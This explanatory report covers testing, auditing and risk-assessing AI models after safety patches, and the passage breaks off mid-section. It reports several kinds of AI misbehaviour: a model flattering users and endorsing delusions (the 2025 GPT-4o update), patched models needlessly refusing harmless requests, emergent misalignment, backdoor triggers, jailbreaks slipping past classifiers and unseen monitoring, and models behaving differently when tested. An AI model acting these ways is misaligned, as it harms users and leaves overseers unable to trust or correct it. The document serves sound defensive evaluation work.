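Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours did not fully return to their original levels.

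Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give a reason to be careful with such results. They repeatedly trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, and the repair held when they tried to misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared. They studied only one model, so this doesn't overturn OpenAI's result on GPT-4o, but anyone who claims a quick repair should check that a difference in answer length doesn't explain it.

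Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary, helpful conversations. The resulting model gave almost no bad answers to the standard questions. When they asked it to answer in the form of a Python string, which resembled the insecure-code training data, the rate of bad answers was about ten times higher, at 0.41%. That is only about ten answers in 2,400, and most came from two of the eight questions.

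The gap was much larger when training mixed good and bad examples in one round. With insecure code making up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time in the coding format and less than 0.4% of the time without it. One of Betley's seemingly clean controls also produced misaligned answers in some contexts. A GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure code for teaching gave them 7.1% of the time when the question mentioned a class, although GPT-4o hardly did.

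Qi and colleagues had already created this problem deliberately. Their model gave answers with the highest harmfulness rating to 4.2% of plain requests and to 63.3% of the same requests with a hidden trigger added. An unplanned trigger is just as easy to miss, so a developer who trains away a bad behaviour should also test the model on prompts resembling the data that caused the behaviour.

Replaying jailbreaks is a poor way to find emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues tested a misaligned model on a standard set of harmful requests and found no strong sign of the problem, because the model mostly differed in giving harmful answers to harmless questions.

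### How much of this applies to safety patches

Most of these experiments didn't involve a safety patch. Betley and Wang used deliberately bad examples, Qi used the sort of data a customer might use to adapt a model, and Mushtaq set out to remove refusals. These experiments show that narrow training can change behavior far from its target, but not how often a carefully made patch does this. The repairs by Chen and colleagues are more like a safety patch, and they also showed that fixing one failure could make another worse.

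*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) studied actual repairs, using 400 cases in which one of eight open models had given usable harmful help. It tested four steering methods on four of the models. For each case, it included 19 variants of the harmful request and ten harmless requests, five with a similar structure and five with similarly alarming vocabulary. Some methods blocked the harmful variants well but also refused many of the harmless requests, even when the model's MMLU score barely changed. The models were small, but refusing harmless requests is probably the most common side effect of a safety patch.

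A patch's side effects can also depend on its strength. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) describes an attempt to restore refusals in a Llama 2 model that had lost them through fine-tuning. Attacks almost stopped working once the strength of the correction was above 0.8. Above 1.2, the model refused so many harmless requests that its usefulness dropped quickly. A developer who measured only the attacks would have had no reason to keep the strength below 1.2.

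A good score on the behaviour a patch targets can also be misleading. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), risky financial advice raised a large Llama model's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. After the researchers steered the model towards honesty, one version scored 79.4% on an honesty test, compared with 56.3% for the original model, but still gave misaligned answers 24.2% of the time.

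### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known side effect in a deployed product came from a routine update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

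Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests, including its behavioural tests, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's pre-launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users. OpenAI had to choose between the good results and the testers' unease, and it launched the update.

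The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI used thumbs ratings among its measures in such trials and had just trained the model partly on those ratings. A model that had learned to please raters would do well in such a trial.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users reported that ChatGPT had become excessively flattering and supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). By Sunday OpenAI agreed that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

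OpenAI then changed its review process:

- Problems such as deception, hallucination (stating made-up facts) and poor personality can now block a launch, even if the evidence is only indirect or a matter of judgement.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the launch process, and the views of expert testers get more weight.
- Some updates first go to volunteers who agree to give feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and lists their known limitations.

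These are sensible changes, although the first depends on OpenAI being willing to delay a popular update because a few testers dislike it. The account gives no scores for the two versions, so outsiders can't tell how large the change was. The update wasn't a security patch, but a patch made through similar training can go wrong in the same way, and its developer will usually have less time to notice.

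### Running the same prompts before and after

To measure side effects, testers run the same prompts on the old and new versions and compare the results prompt by prompt. General exams belong in the set but aren't enough, since MMLU scores barely moved in the Canesse and Mushtaq experiments. The earlier cases suggest what else to include:

| Prompts | Side effect they can reveal | Where it appeared |
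|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests that resemble the attack | Needless refusals | Canesse and colleagues |
| Forbidden requests in other areas | Weaker refusals | Qi and colleagues; Mushtaq and colleagues |
| Harmless questions asking for advice or opinions | Harmful or hostile answers | Wang and colleagues |
| The same questions in the style of the training data | Bad behaviour that ordinary wording doesn't bring out | Dubiński and colleagues |
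| Personal conversations in which the user is wrong or upset | Flattery and bad encouragement | The GPT-4o update |

Suppose the testers run 2,000 prompts, and failures rise from 60 on the old version to 80 on the new one. Comparing the prompts individually shows 40 new failures and 20 repairs:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passed | 1,900 | 40 |
| Old version failed | 20 | 40 |

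If the patch made no overall difference, the 60 prompts whose results changed should divide about equally between new failures and repairs. The usual check, McNemar's test, divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum:

z = (40 − 20) / √(40 + 20) ≈ 2.6

An imbalance this large, in either direction, would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

Testers who treated the two runs as separate samples would compare failure rates of 3% and 4%. The standard error of the difference is √(0.035 × 0.965 × 2/2,000), or about 0.0058, which gives a z-score of about 1.7. Chance would produce a difference that large about 9% of the time, so the testers would miss the change by the usual 5% standard. This calculation treats differences in difficulty between prompts as noise, even though both versions faced the same prompts.

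McNemar's test compares only the number of new failures with the number of repairs. Thirty of each would give a z of zero, even if the repairs were trivial and the new failures dangerous. People should therefore read every new failure and report results separately for each behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways, and that a low overall rate can hide a large shift in one behaviour.

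Some test results will change by chance. Running the tests twice on the old version shows how many changes to expect without a patch. The testers can then rerun each newly failed test several times on both versions to find out which tests fail more often after the patch.

Running many tests creates false alarms too. A team that runs 50 independent tests at the 5% standard has a 92% chance of at least one alarm when nothing has changed. Retesting any behaviour that raises an alarm, using fresh prompts, makes more sense than tightening the standard to 0.1%, which would dismiss the rise from 60 to 80 failures.

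Testers need large samples to find rare side effects, even if they pick the right kind of prompt. At the 0.41% rate that Dubiński and colleagues found, 200 independent attempts would produce no examples about 44% of the time.

### Comparing gaps between groups

A patch can also change which users a system's errors affect. A new classifier might, for example, block harmless requests more often in one language than in another. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, studied how reliably a paired audit detects such changes. They simulated predictive models, which are simpler than chatbots, and ran an updated and an unchanged version on the same fresh cases over ten periods. They estimated whether updating had widened or narrowed the gap between two groups in how often the model correctly identified positive cases.

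They declared a change only if the whole 95% uncertainty interval lay beyond half a percentage point. In 2,000 audits, they compared two common ways of placing that interval, using identical data and intervals of identical width:

| | Percentile interval | Basic interval |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals that contained the true change | 92.2% | 84.55% |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong decisions | 3 | 43 |
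| Inconclusive audits | 1,919 | 1,581 |
| Wrong decisions as a share of all decisions | 3.7% | 10.3% |

The basic interval led to about five times as many decisions as the other method, so an organisation that wanted clear answers might well prefer it. But more than a tenth of those decisions were wrong, including 13 false declarations that the gap had narrowed. These figures come from one selected setting, and neither method was better in every simulation.

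The size of a gap can't be negative, so random error makes small gaps look larger. Suppose the old version treats two groups equally and the new one has a gap of five points. With 500 cases from one group and 2,000 from the other in each period, random error adds about two points to the old version's apparent gap and almost nothing to the new one's. On average, the measured gap therefore widens by only three points instead of five. Averaging over more periods makes the estimate steadier but doesn't remove this bias. McNemar's test avoids it by counting failures and repairs directly.

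A gap between groups can also narrow only because one group now gets worse results. Ceross and Zhu illustrate this with false positive rates on US Census employment data. Updating the model narrowed the average gap between Black and white people by 0.7 points when every record counted equally, but widened it by 0.5 points when they weighted the records to represent the population. The false positive rate for Black people rose under both methods. Ceross and Zhu therefore recommend reporting each group's rate as well as the gap, and deciding how large a change matters before seeing the results.

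### Comparing the models' internals

Prompts reveal only the behaviour they bring out. A developer with both sets of weights can also compare what happens inside the two versions, which researchers call model diffing. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that even narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in the differences between the two versions' activations.

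Wang and colleagues used this approach to study emergent misalignment in GPT-4o:

1. They trained a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's internal calculations into 2.1 million features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas.
2. They ran the same prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and picked the 1,000 features that had become most active.
3. They strengthened and weakened features to see which ones changed the model's behaviour, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.
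4. They read the texts that activated those ten most strongly.

One feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. The increase in its activity separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. The best argument for the method is that this activity also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the prompt tests still showed no misalignment.

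Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had an easy case. They already knew what bad behaviour to look for, had prompts that produced it, and compared models separated by a short, narrow round of training. When they ranked features using only the training data, the important ones were still in the top 100, but a person would have had to recognise them among the others. In another study, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), 7% to 27% of features shifted after fine-tuning, and most of those appeared unrelated to alignment.

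Crosscoders are a newer tool that learns one set of features for both models, which makes it easier to spot features that only one of them has. But Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues found in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) that existing crosscoders work poorly on narrow fine-tuning, which patches often involve. Their improved version worked on ten models with deliberately built-in changes, though no model had more than nine billion weights. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends crosscoders as a first step towards finding unknown differences, which researchers then have to confirm by other methods.

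Internal changes don't always match behaviour, either. Rao and colleagues looked for a sudden shift in the weights that earlier work had linked to emergent misalignment, and found that it didn't consistently coincide with bad answers. An internal comparison that finds nothing unexpected is therefore weak evidence that a patch is safe. An unexpected change is more useful, because testers can write new prompts to find out what it does. Outside auditors can make this comparison only if the developer gives them access to both versions, so the developer should keep the old weights at least until the re-test is over.

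## Updating the risk assessment

After testing a patch, the developer has to work out which conclusions of the last risk assessment still hold. Starting again would throw away good evidence, but correcting only the passage about the failed safeguard could leave other conclusions without support. A more practical method is to revise the assessment claim by claim:

1. List the safety claims.
2. Link each claim to its evidence, and to the parts of the system that the evidence depended on.
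3. Mark the claims whose evidence depended on the failed safeguard or the changed part.
4. Renew the evidence for those claims, then recalculate the overall risk.

This is easiest if the assessment is already a safety case, because its claims are already linked to their evidence.

### Five claims after a jailbreak

Suppose a company concludes in May that its public model poses an acceptably low risk of cyber misuse. In July, someone finds a jailbreak that the company's malware classifier doesn't detect. The table shows which of the company's five claims need new evidence under two possible repairs.

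| Claim | Evidence from May | Company retrains only the classifier | Company retrains the main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Even without safeguards, the model can't carry out a full attack on a well-defended network | Capability tests on the May weights | Still holds | Needs new evidence |
| 2. At most 0.5% of serious attempts get past the safeguards | Expert attacks on the model and classifier together | Needs new evidence | Needs new evidence |
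| 3. Staff detect anyone who gets past the safeguards within two days | A drill using conversations the classifier had flagged | Needs new evidence | Needs new evidence |
| 4. The model behaves in use as it did in testing | Behaviour tests on the May weights | Still holds | Needs new evidence |
| 5. The company can contain a serious flaw within ten days | Two drills | Add the July response | Add the July response |

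Claim 3 is easy to overlook because nobody changed the monitoring process. But staff review only the conversations that the classifier flags, so they never see the attacks it misses. The company had counted the classifier and the monitoring as two layers of protection, even though a failure of the classifier could defeat both.

The July response is better evidence for claim 5 than either drill. If containment took 14 days, the company has to improve its procedure or stop claiming that it can contain an incident in ten. Claim 1 could also fail under either repair if the jailbroken model did something it had seemed unable to do in the capability tests.

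The company should trace where else it used the same testing methods, as well as the same parts. If the testers missed the jailbreak in May because they tried only short exchanges, and the company tested its biology safeguards the same way, it needs to review the biology assessment too.

A claim that needs new evidence may still be true. The company can replace it with a weaker claim, such as that at most 1% of attempts get through, and check whether the overall risk is still acceptable.

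*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a framework for autonomous systems that offers a way to order the work. It includes an estimate of the effort needed to produce the evidence for each claim. After a change, engineers rank the affected claims by this effort and by importance to safety. Software reruns the checks that take little effort, and people handle the complex or high-stakes ones. The invented company could replay attacks on the new classifier the same day. A new monitoring drill takes longer to organise, but the company shouldn't leave it until last, because poor monitoring would hide other failures.

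Software can also help find the affected claims. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes methods that follow recorded links between parts of a system and parts of its safety argument. One of these methods still needs people to remove false alarms. A larger limitation is that software can follow only recorded links, and in May the company might well not have recorded that its monitoring depended on the classifier.

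### What the original assessment has to record

An assessment can be too vague to update. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers spent about four person-months reviewing a safety case for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend.

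The reviewers found the case unusually explicit for a public AI safety document. But they couldn't tell whether "the model" meant only the language model or also its tools, memory and guardrails. Without knowing this, nobody can say whether a new tool or classifier changes the system the case covers.

One recommendation is that a safety case state how long it is valid and what observed behaviour would invalidate it. This is especially important when the case depends on what a model can't do. DeepMind's safety case for Gemini relied partly on the model having too little situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) to cause severe harm, but developers want models to have some of this awareness because it makes them more useful.

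A claim can also lose support without any change to the model. DeepMind had reasoned that a misaligned AI would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. The reviewers pointed to two accidents, a faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in 2024 and a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 2012. Accidents are imperfect comparisons with deliberate sabotage, but these show that one bad change can get through ordinary controls without any stealth. A developer should revisit a claim after a good counterexample, as it would after a new jailbreak.

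### Which results carry over to the patched model

Even claims that need new evidence may not need entirely new tests. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, uses the term projectibility for whether results from observed cases support a conclusion about unobserved ones. A company makes this kind of inference when it relies in August on a test from May.

Reynolds compares the evidence and the conclusion on five points. For claim 2, the comparison might look like this:

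| | Evidence from May | Conclusion the company needs in August |
|---|---|---|
| Object | May weights with classifier version 3 | May weights with classifier version 4 |
| Population | Attacks by hired experts, using techniques known in May | Attacks by real users, including the July technique |
| Conditions | Web browsing off | Web browsing on |
| Outcome | A harmful answer to one request | Useful help with a whole attack |
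| Period | Two weeks in May | The next six months |

All five entries differ, even though the product has kept its name. The comparison also shows that the company has turned on web browsing since the audit. That change is unrelated to the patch but could matter just as much.

For each difference, the company needs evidence, which Reynolds calls a bridge, that the difference doesn't affect the conclusion. A file comparison showing that the weights haven't changed is a good bridge for claims 1 and 4, provided the other conditions match. It provides little support for claim 2, which depends on the classifier.

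Reynolds doesn't expect developers to repeat a whole evaluation after every release. They can often keep the task definitions, the rules for choosing test cases, the reference answers and the scoring method, along with evidence about unchanged parts. If the model has changed materially since it was tested, they need new results for claims about its answers. Reusing the earlier material saves much of the work of designing a test, but developers still have to run it.

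To compare the old and new versions prompt by prompt, auditors also need to have kept the result for each question. Reynolds cites a dataset in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In a typical comparison, the average score moved by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average.

Two sound results can give a wrong answer when combined. In an example from Reynolds, reviewers catch 90% of the defects in legal drafts written by several AI systems. The systems with the highest benchmark scores mostly make a kind of error that reviewers tend to miss, so the 90% figure overstates how well review works for them. The same could happen with safeguards. If monitoring caught 90% of the attackers who got past the old classifier, it might catch far fewer of those who get past the new one, because the new classifier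 blocks the obvious attacks. The company should measure how well monitoring catches attacks that get past the current classifier.

The five-point comparison doesn't determine how large a difference has to be before it matters. If applied very strictly, it would require new evidence for almost everything after any patch. The developer has to judge which differences could plausibly change the result, and should write down its reasons so that others can challenge them.

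### Planning for safeguards to weaken

Most assessments describe safeguards as they were at launch. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) accounts for safeguards becoming less effective after release, when many more people start attacking them. Its example is a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that the assistant's safeguards keep the expected harm below a set threshold.

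Testers try to get the assistant to fulfil a collection of harmful requests, and the developer records how much time they spend getting past the safeguards. A separate test measures how much time account bans would add. The developer then estimates annual risk with this formula:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *p(t)* gives the chance of success after time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how long people keep trying. In this model, safeguards reduce risk by making attempts take longer, so more people give up.

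Suppose a novice needs 120 answers and can use two a day. Without safeguards, that takes 60 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 40 days, the novice reaches the same chance of success on day 100, and anyone who gives up after 80 days never reaches it. A universal jailbreak could cut the extra 40 days to almost nothing.

The imaginary developer follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps testing after release and lets the testers look for jailbreaks on social media and black markets, as real attackers would. If it predicts from a test that the risk will exceed the threshold, it improves the safeguards or restricts access within one month.

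Clymer and colleagues tested whether a month is fast enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that appears suddenly and that nobody fixes. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because attackers needed time to make use of the answers. That margin is comfortable, but it depends on invented inputs, and they call the one-month limit arbitrary. They also assume that the jailbreak doesn't increase the number of attempts, which seems doubtful if it becomes widely known. A month would be far too slow for harm that someone could cause in a few days, a problem they leave open.

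They also propose testing patching speed. Their developer retrains its models every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, but testers may find so few that an ordinary evaluation hardly tests this process. The developer can therefore make several variants of each jailbreak, give them to different testers, and measure how much harmful help each tester gets before a patch stops them. The invented company could use the same test for claim 5. Unlike a drill on paper, it would show how quickly the company can stop a technique and its variants.

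Clymer and colleagues describe their risk model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs and warn that very cautious assumptions could produce false alarms. Its design is still useful for patching because a new jailbreak changes an estimate that the developer already updates regularly.

### Deciding when to update

A dynamic safety case is a safety case that engineers revise throughout a system's life. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli introduced the term, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024). In 2024, Carlan and colleagues proposed a Dynamic Safety Case Management System for advanced AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds on that idea by linking safety claims to live measurements.

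UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires measurements of this sort, called safety performance indicators, which can show when a claim may no longer be true. For claim 3, the invented company could track how long staff take to detect a successful attack, and revisit the claim if it takes longer than two days. But *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) finds that existing approaches give limited guidance on using such measurements for continuing assurance.

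An indicator shouldn't depend on the safeguard it checks. For example, the number of requests a classifier blocks won't rise when it misses a new attack. Bounty reports and random samples of unflagged conversations are better indicators, although a small sample will miss rare attacks.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) listed when and how to update a case after deployment as a subject for further research. Two years later, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, found no agreement on how often to update risk models at a workshop with 22 experts. Participants did generally agree that important new evidence should prompt an update, and that a fixed schedule alone isn't enough. Examples of such evidence include:

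- the release of a much more capable model
- a new kind of attack campaign
- results from a new capability evaluation
- the failure of an important assumption

Updating on a schedule can be too slow when conditions change quickly, and it wastes effort when nothing has changed. But an update based on evidence happens only if someone notices the evidence and has the authority to act on it. Small changes can also accumulate without any of them seeming important, as with the web browsing in the invented example. It makes sense to update the assessment after significant evidence and also to give it an expiry date, in case nobody notices the evidence. Laws and codes may also set dates for updates.

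Workshop participants also suggested tracking the assumptions behind each number in a risk model, with the supporting evidence and level of confidence. The people who maintain the model can then see which assumptions are affected by new information, which could come from incident databases, threat intelligence and usage logs. Outsiders may struggle to keep the assumptions up to date because providers control their own usage logs.

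### How much risk ten days can add

The assessment has to cover the time before a patch as well as the patched system, as a simple calculation shows. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk from the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. The calculation here counts harmful events instead of damage, and all its figures are illustrative.

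Suppose attackers make 200 serious attempts a year, 0.5% get past the safeguards, and 2% of those cause harm:

200 × 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.02 harmful events a year

That is one event every 50 years on average. Now suppose a flaw raises the share that gets past the safeguards from 0.5% to 20% for ten days:

200 × (10/365) × 0.20 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0219 harmful events

The same ten days would normally have accounted for about 0.0005 events, so the flaw added about 0.0214. That is slightly more than the risk from an entire normal year. Changing the assumptions gives these results:

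| Situation | Harmful events added |
|---|---|
| The flaw stays open for ten days | 0.021 |
| The company contains it after two days | 0.004 |
| It stays open for ten days, and attempts triple because the technique becomes public | 0.065 |
| After the patch, 1% of attempts get through for a year instead of 0.5% | 0.020 |

In the last row, a patch that leaves the safeguards slightly weaker than before adds almost as much risk over a year as the original flaw did in ten days. Quick containment prevents most of the short-term risk, but the company also needs an accurate estimate of the patched system's failure rate.

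The comparison with a normal year is more reliable than the totals. Both the 200 attempts and the 2% cancel out when the added risk is divided by the annual risk:

(10/365) × (0.20 − 0.005)/0.005 ≈ 1.07

This helps because the number of attempts is hard to estimate. Murray and colleagues found that experts' estimates of AI's effect on quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than their estimates of its effect on probabilities. Murray and colleagues also advise against using the study's exact numbers for decisions.

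The cancellation works only if the flaw changes neither the number of attempts nor the 2%. A broad jailbreak might help with a whole attack where earlier ones gave only fragments, which would make the 2% too low. But attackers who need months of help may get little use from a flaw that lasts ten days, as in the simulation by Clymer and colleagues. The ten days also have to start when attackers could first use the technique, which may be well before anyone reported it.

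### Estimating how many flaws remain

Fixing a flaw leaves one fewer in the system, but discovering it is also evidence about how many the system had to begin with. The Gamma-Poisson model, a standard statistical method, shows how this evidence can raise the estimate of how many flaws remain, even after a successful patch.

The method assumes that expert testers find flaws at random, at a constant average rate. Nobody knows that rate, so the developer starts with a gamma distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible value is. Two numbers define the curve, the shape parameter and the rate parameter. Dividing the shape parameter by the rate parameter gives the average estimate of how often testers find flaws.

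Suppose the developer starts with a shape of 1 and a rate of 2, measured in thousands of hours of testing. Its initial estimate is 1/2, or 0.5 findings per thousand hours. This is close to the rate in Anthropic's tests of its January 2026 classifier system, which produced one high-risk finding in more than 1,700 hours, or roughly 0.6 per thousand.

Testers then find one flaw in the next 500 hours. To update the estimate, the developer adds the number of findings to the shape and the thousands of hours to the rate:

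(1 + 1)/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8 findings per thousand hours

If the testers had found nothing, the estimate would have fallen to 1/2.5, or 0.4. The single finding also raises the estimated chance of at least one more in the next thousand hours from 33% to 49%. The uncertainty is still large, with a 95% range of about 0.1 to 2.2 findings per thousand hours.

The estimate describes how often testers find new flaws, so the reported flaw still counts after it is patched. If the patch fixes only that flaw, the developer would need another 1,500 hours of testing with no new findings to bring the estimate back to 0.5.

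*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes a dynamic safety case that makes similar use of counts from a system in operation. Engineers use the counts to update their starting probabilities, then carry the new probabilities through to the overall risk. For a patched AI model, the inference can fail in several ways:

- The patch fixes a whole class of flaws. Findings from the old system then overstate the rate for the new one, and the developer needs a fresh estimate based on tests of the patched version.
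- The patch creates new flaws, in which case the old findings may understate the rate.
- The testers or their methods improve. A higher rate of findings may then reflect better testing of the same system.
- Several reports describe variants of one weakness. Counting them separately makes the remaining flaws look more numerous than they are.
- The developer already knows roughly how many flaws there are. If good evidence suggests exactly three, then finding and fixing one leaves two.
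- Nobody knows how many hours of searching led to the report. This is common with public bounty programmes, where most people who find nothing never report their time.

The result also depends on how much earlier evidence the starting estimate represents. A shape of 10 and a rate of 20 still give an initial average of 0.5, but they represent ten times as much evidence. One finding in 500 hours then raises the estimate only to 11/20.5, or about 0.54. A developer should therefore choose its starting numbers before it sees the new finding, and show how the result changes with other reasonable choices.

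The annual risk should also include the estimated remaining flaws. Suppose skilled attackers spend 2,000 hours a year searching, find flaws at the same rate as the testers, and each flaw causes an average of 0.0214 harmful events before the company contains it. At the initial rate of 0.5 flaws per 1,000 hours, they would find one flaw a year, and the total annual risk would be about 0.041 events. At the updated rate of 0.8, they would find 1.6, and the total would be about 0.054. The company's original figure of 0.02 left out these flaws, so it was too low even before the July report.

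## Deciding between a targeted re-test, a partial re-audit and a full audit

Once a revised risk assessment shows which conclusions a flaw has weakened, someone has to decide how much new testing to pay for. A targeted re-test is usually enough if the patch left the weights alone and the last audit had predicted flaws of that kind. A partial re-audit makes sense when the flaw showed that the audit was wrong about something, or when the patch changed the model itself. The case for a full audit is strongest when the flaw discredits the audit's methods, when the model behaves differently under test than in normal use, or when many small changes have accumulated since anyone examined the whole system.

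### What published proposals recommend

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) offer a detailed scheme for keeping audits current, but they admit there is no consensus on what should trigger a new certification. AI auditors have no threshold for changes in a model's abilities comparable to those financial auditors use to decide when an error is large enough to matter.

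Their solution is to stop treating an audit as a single event. Auditors would examine each claim about as often as its subject changes:

| Subject of the claim | When to examine it |
|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, security, incident response | Once or twice a year |
| Training runs, releases, incidents | After each one |
| The live service's behaviour and settings, and how people use it | Continuously, with automated monitoring |

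Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. A material change to any of them would flag or downgrade the certificate until somebody had reviewed it. Under this scheme, a patch would rarely lead to a full audit, because a new classifier doesn't justify re-examining a company's safety culture six months early. A flaw could justify a full audit if it exposed a failed process, for instance if three people had reported it and nobody acted. Brundage and colleagues also warn auditors against overreacting to changes.

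*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) recommends a new assessment at planned intervals and after important changes, such as retraining, changed safeguards, or attacks discovered since the last assessment. Each time, the auditor should identify which earlier conclusions the change may have affected and check whether the evidence still supports them. Almost any patched vulnerability involves both a new attack and a changed safeguard, so a patch will almost always meet these triggers, which don't determine how extensive the reassessment should be.

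Owotogbe and colleagues drew their requirements from 74 published studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. The ratings were mostly favourable, but about four in five respondents had no more than three years' experience of assessing or auditing robustness. The team hasn't yet tested the requirements in real audits.

Other researchers emphasise how much evidence a developer can keep. Reynolds would base the amount of re-testing on the stakes, how opaque the change is and how broad the claim is. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), which is about self-improving robots, allows developers to reuse safety evidence only while its assumptions and statistical limits hold.

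*A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025), written for medical AI, is stricter. It treats any modification as a new version of the model and recommends repeating all the original measurements, although not redesigning the evaluation. In practice, it differs from Reynolds mostly on expensive tests. An automated test suite costs little to re-run, so a developer might as well run it after every patch. Weeks of attacks by experts in biology or hacking cost much more, and the questions below mainly help decide when to repeat them.

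### Seven questions

The developer starts with a targeted re-test and expands it if any answer requires more. When the answers call for different scopes, the developer uses the widest one, because a reassuring answer to one question doesn't remove a concern raised by another.

| Question | Minimum scope if the answer is worrying |
|---|---|
| 1. Did the weights change? | Partial re-audit of claims that rely on tests of the old weights |
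| 2. Did the flaw disprove an audit conclusion, or show that the audit's methods could not have found it? | Partial re-audit of everything that depended on the conclusion or the method; full audit if that is most of the assessment |
| 3. Does the flaw reach across several kinds of harm? | Partial re-audit in all the affected areas, unless one simple fault explains the flaw |
| 4. Have capabilities, tools or users changed since the audit? | Partial re-audit of claims that assumed the old ones; full audit for a much more capable model |
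| 5. How many small patches have accumulated? | Full audit once their combined risk justifies the cost |
| 6. Can the auditor see what changed? | Treat every part that the auditor can't check as changed |
| 7. Does the model behave differently when tested? | Full audit, using different methods |

#### 1. Did the weights change?

Retraining one behaviour can alter others, as the experiments on side effects showed. The question should also cover adapters, small sets of extra weights that a developer loads alongside the main ones. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that a harmless-looking adapter may gain wider authority once a live agent loads it. Merging several adapters can also invalidate the assumptions under which testers evaluated each one.

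A system may have changed even when its weight files match. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), memories, search indexes and external files can preserve the effects of an update after the developer removes the code or input that caused it. An agent with a long memory may therefore keep behaving differently after a rollback.

Whether the weights have changed is a good first question because a file comparison takes minutes and leaves little room for argument. But it may give the weights too much importance. Many small rounds of training change nothing that matters, while a new tool or system prompt can transform a product without touching the weights. The rule could also push developers towards patches outside the model even when the fault is inside it. The developer can limit the work by re-running automated tests for every affected claim,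 then using experts only where results have changed or where a failure could cause severe harm.

#### 2. Did the flaw disprove the audit, or escape its methods?

A narrow jailbreak is consistent with an audit that predicted narrow jailbreaks, but a universal one disproves a conclusion that none existed.

A flaw can also discredit an audit method, as in the earlier example of testers who tried only short exchanges. The developer then has to revisit every area the auditors tested that way.

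Every successful attack is one that the auditors either didn't try or didn't get to work, so someone could demand a full audit after every jailbreak, even when one isn't warranted. A practical check is to ask whether ten times as much of the same testing would probably have found the flaw. If so, the sample was too small or the testers were unlucky, and the developer should raise its estimate of the failure rate. If not, the testing method has a gap. Developers will tend to prefer the first explanation, so the original auditors and the person who found the flaw should have a say in which one applies.

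#### 3. Does it reach across several kinds of harm?

A technique that gets a model to help with both hacking and chemical weapons probably defeats something the two sets of safeguards share, such as the model's training to refuse. A patch for the hacking requests could leave the technique working for chemical weapons.

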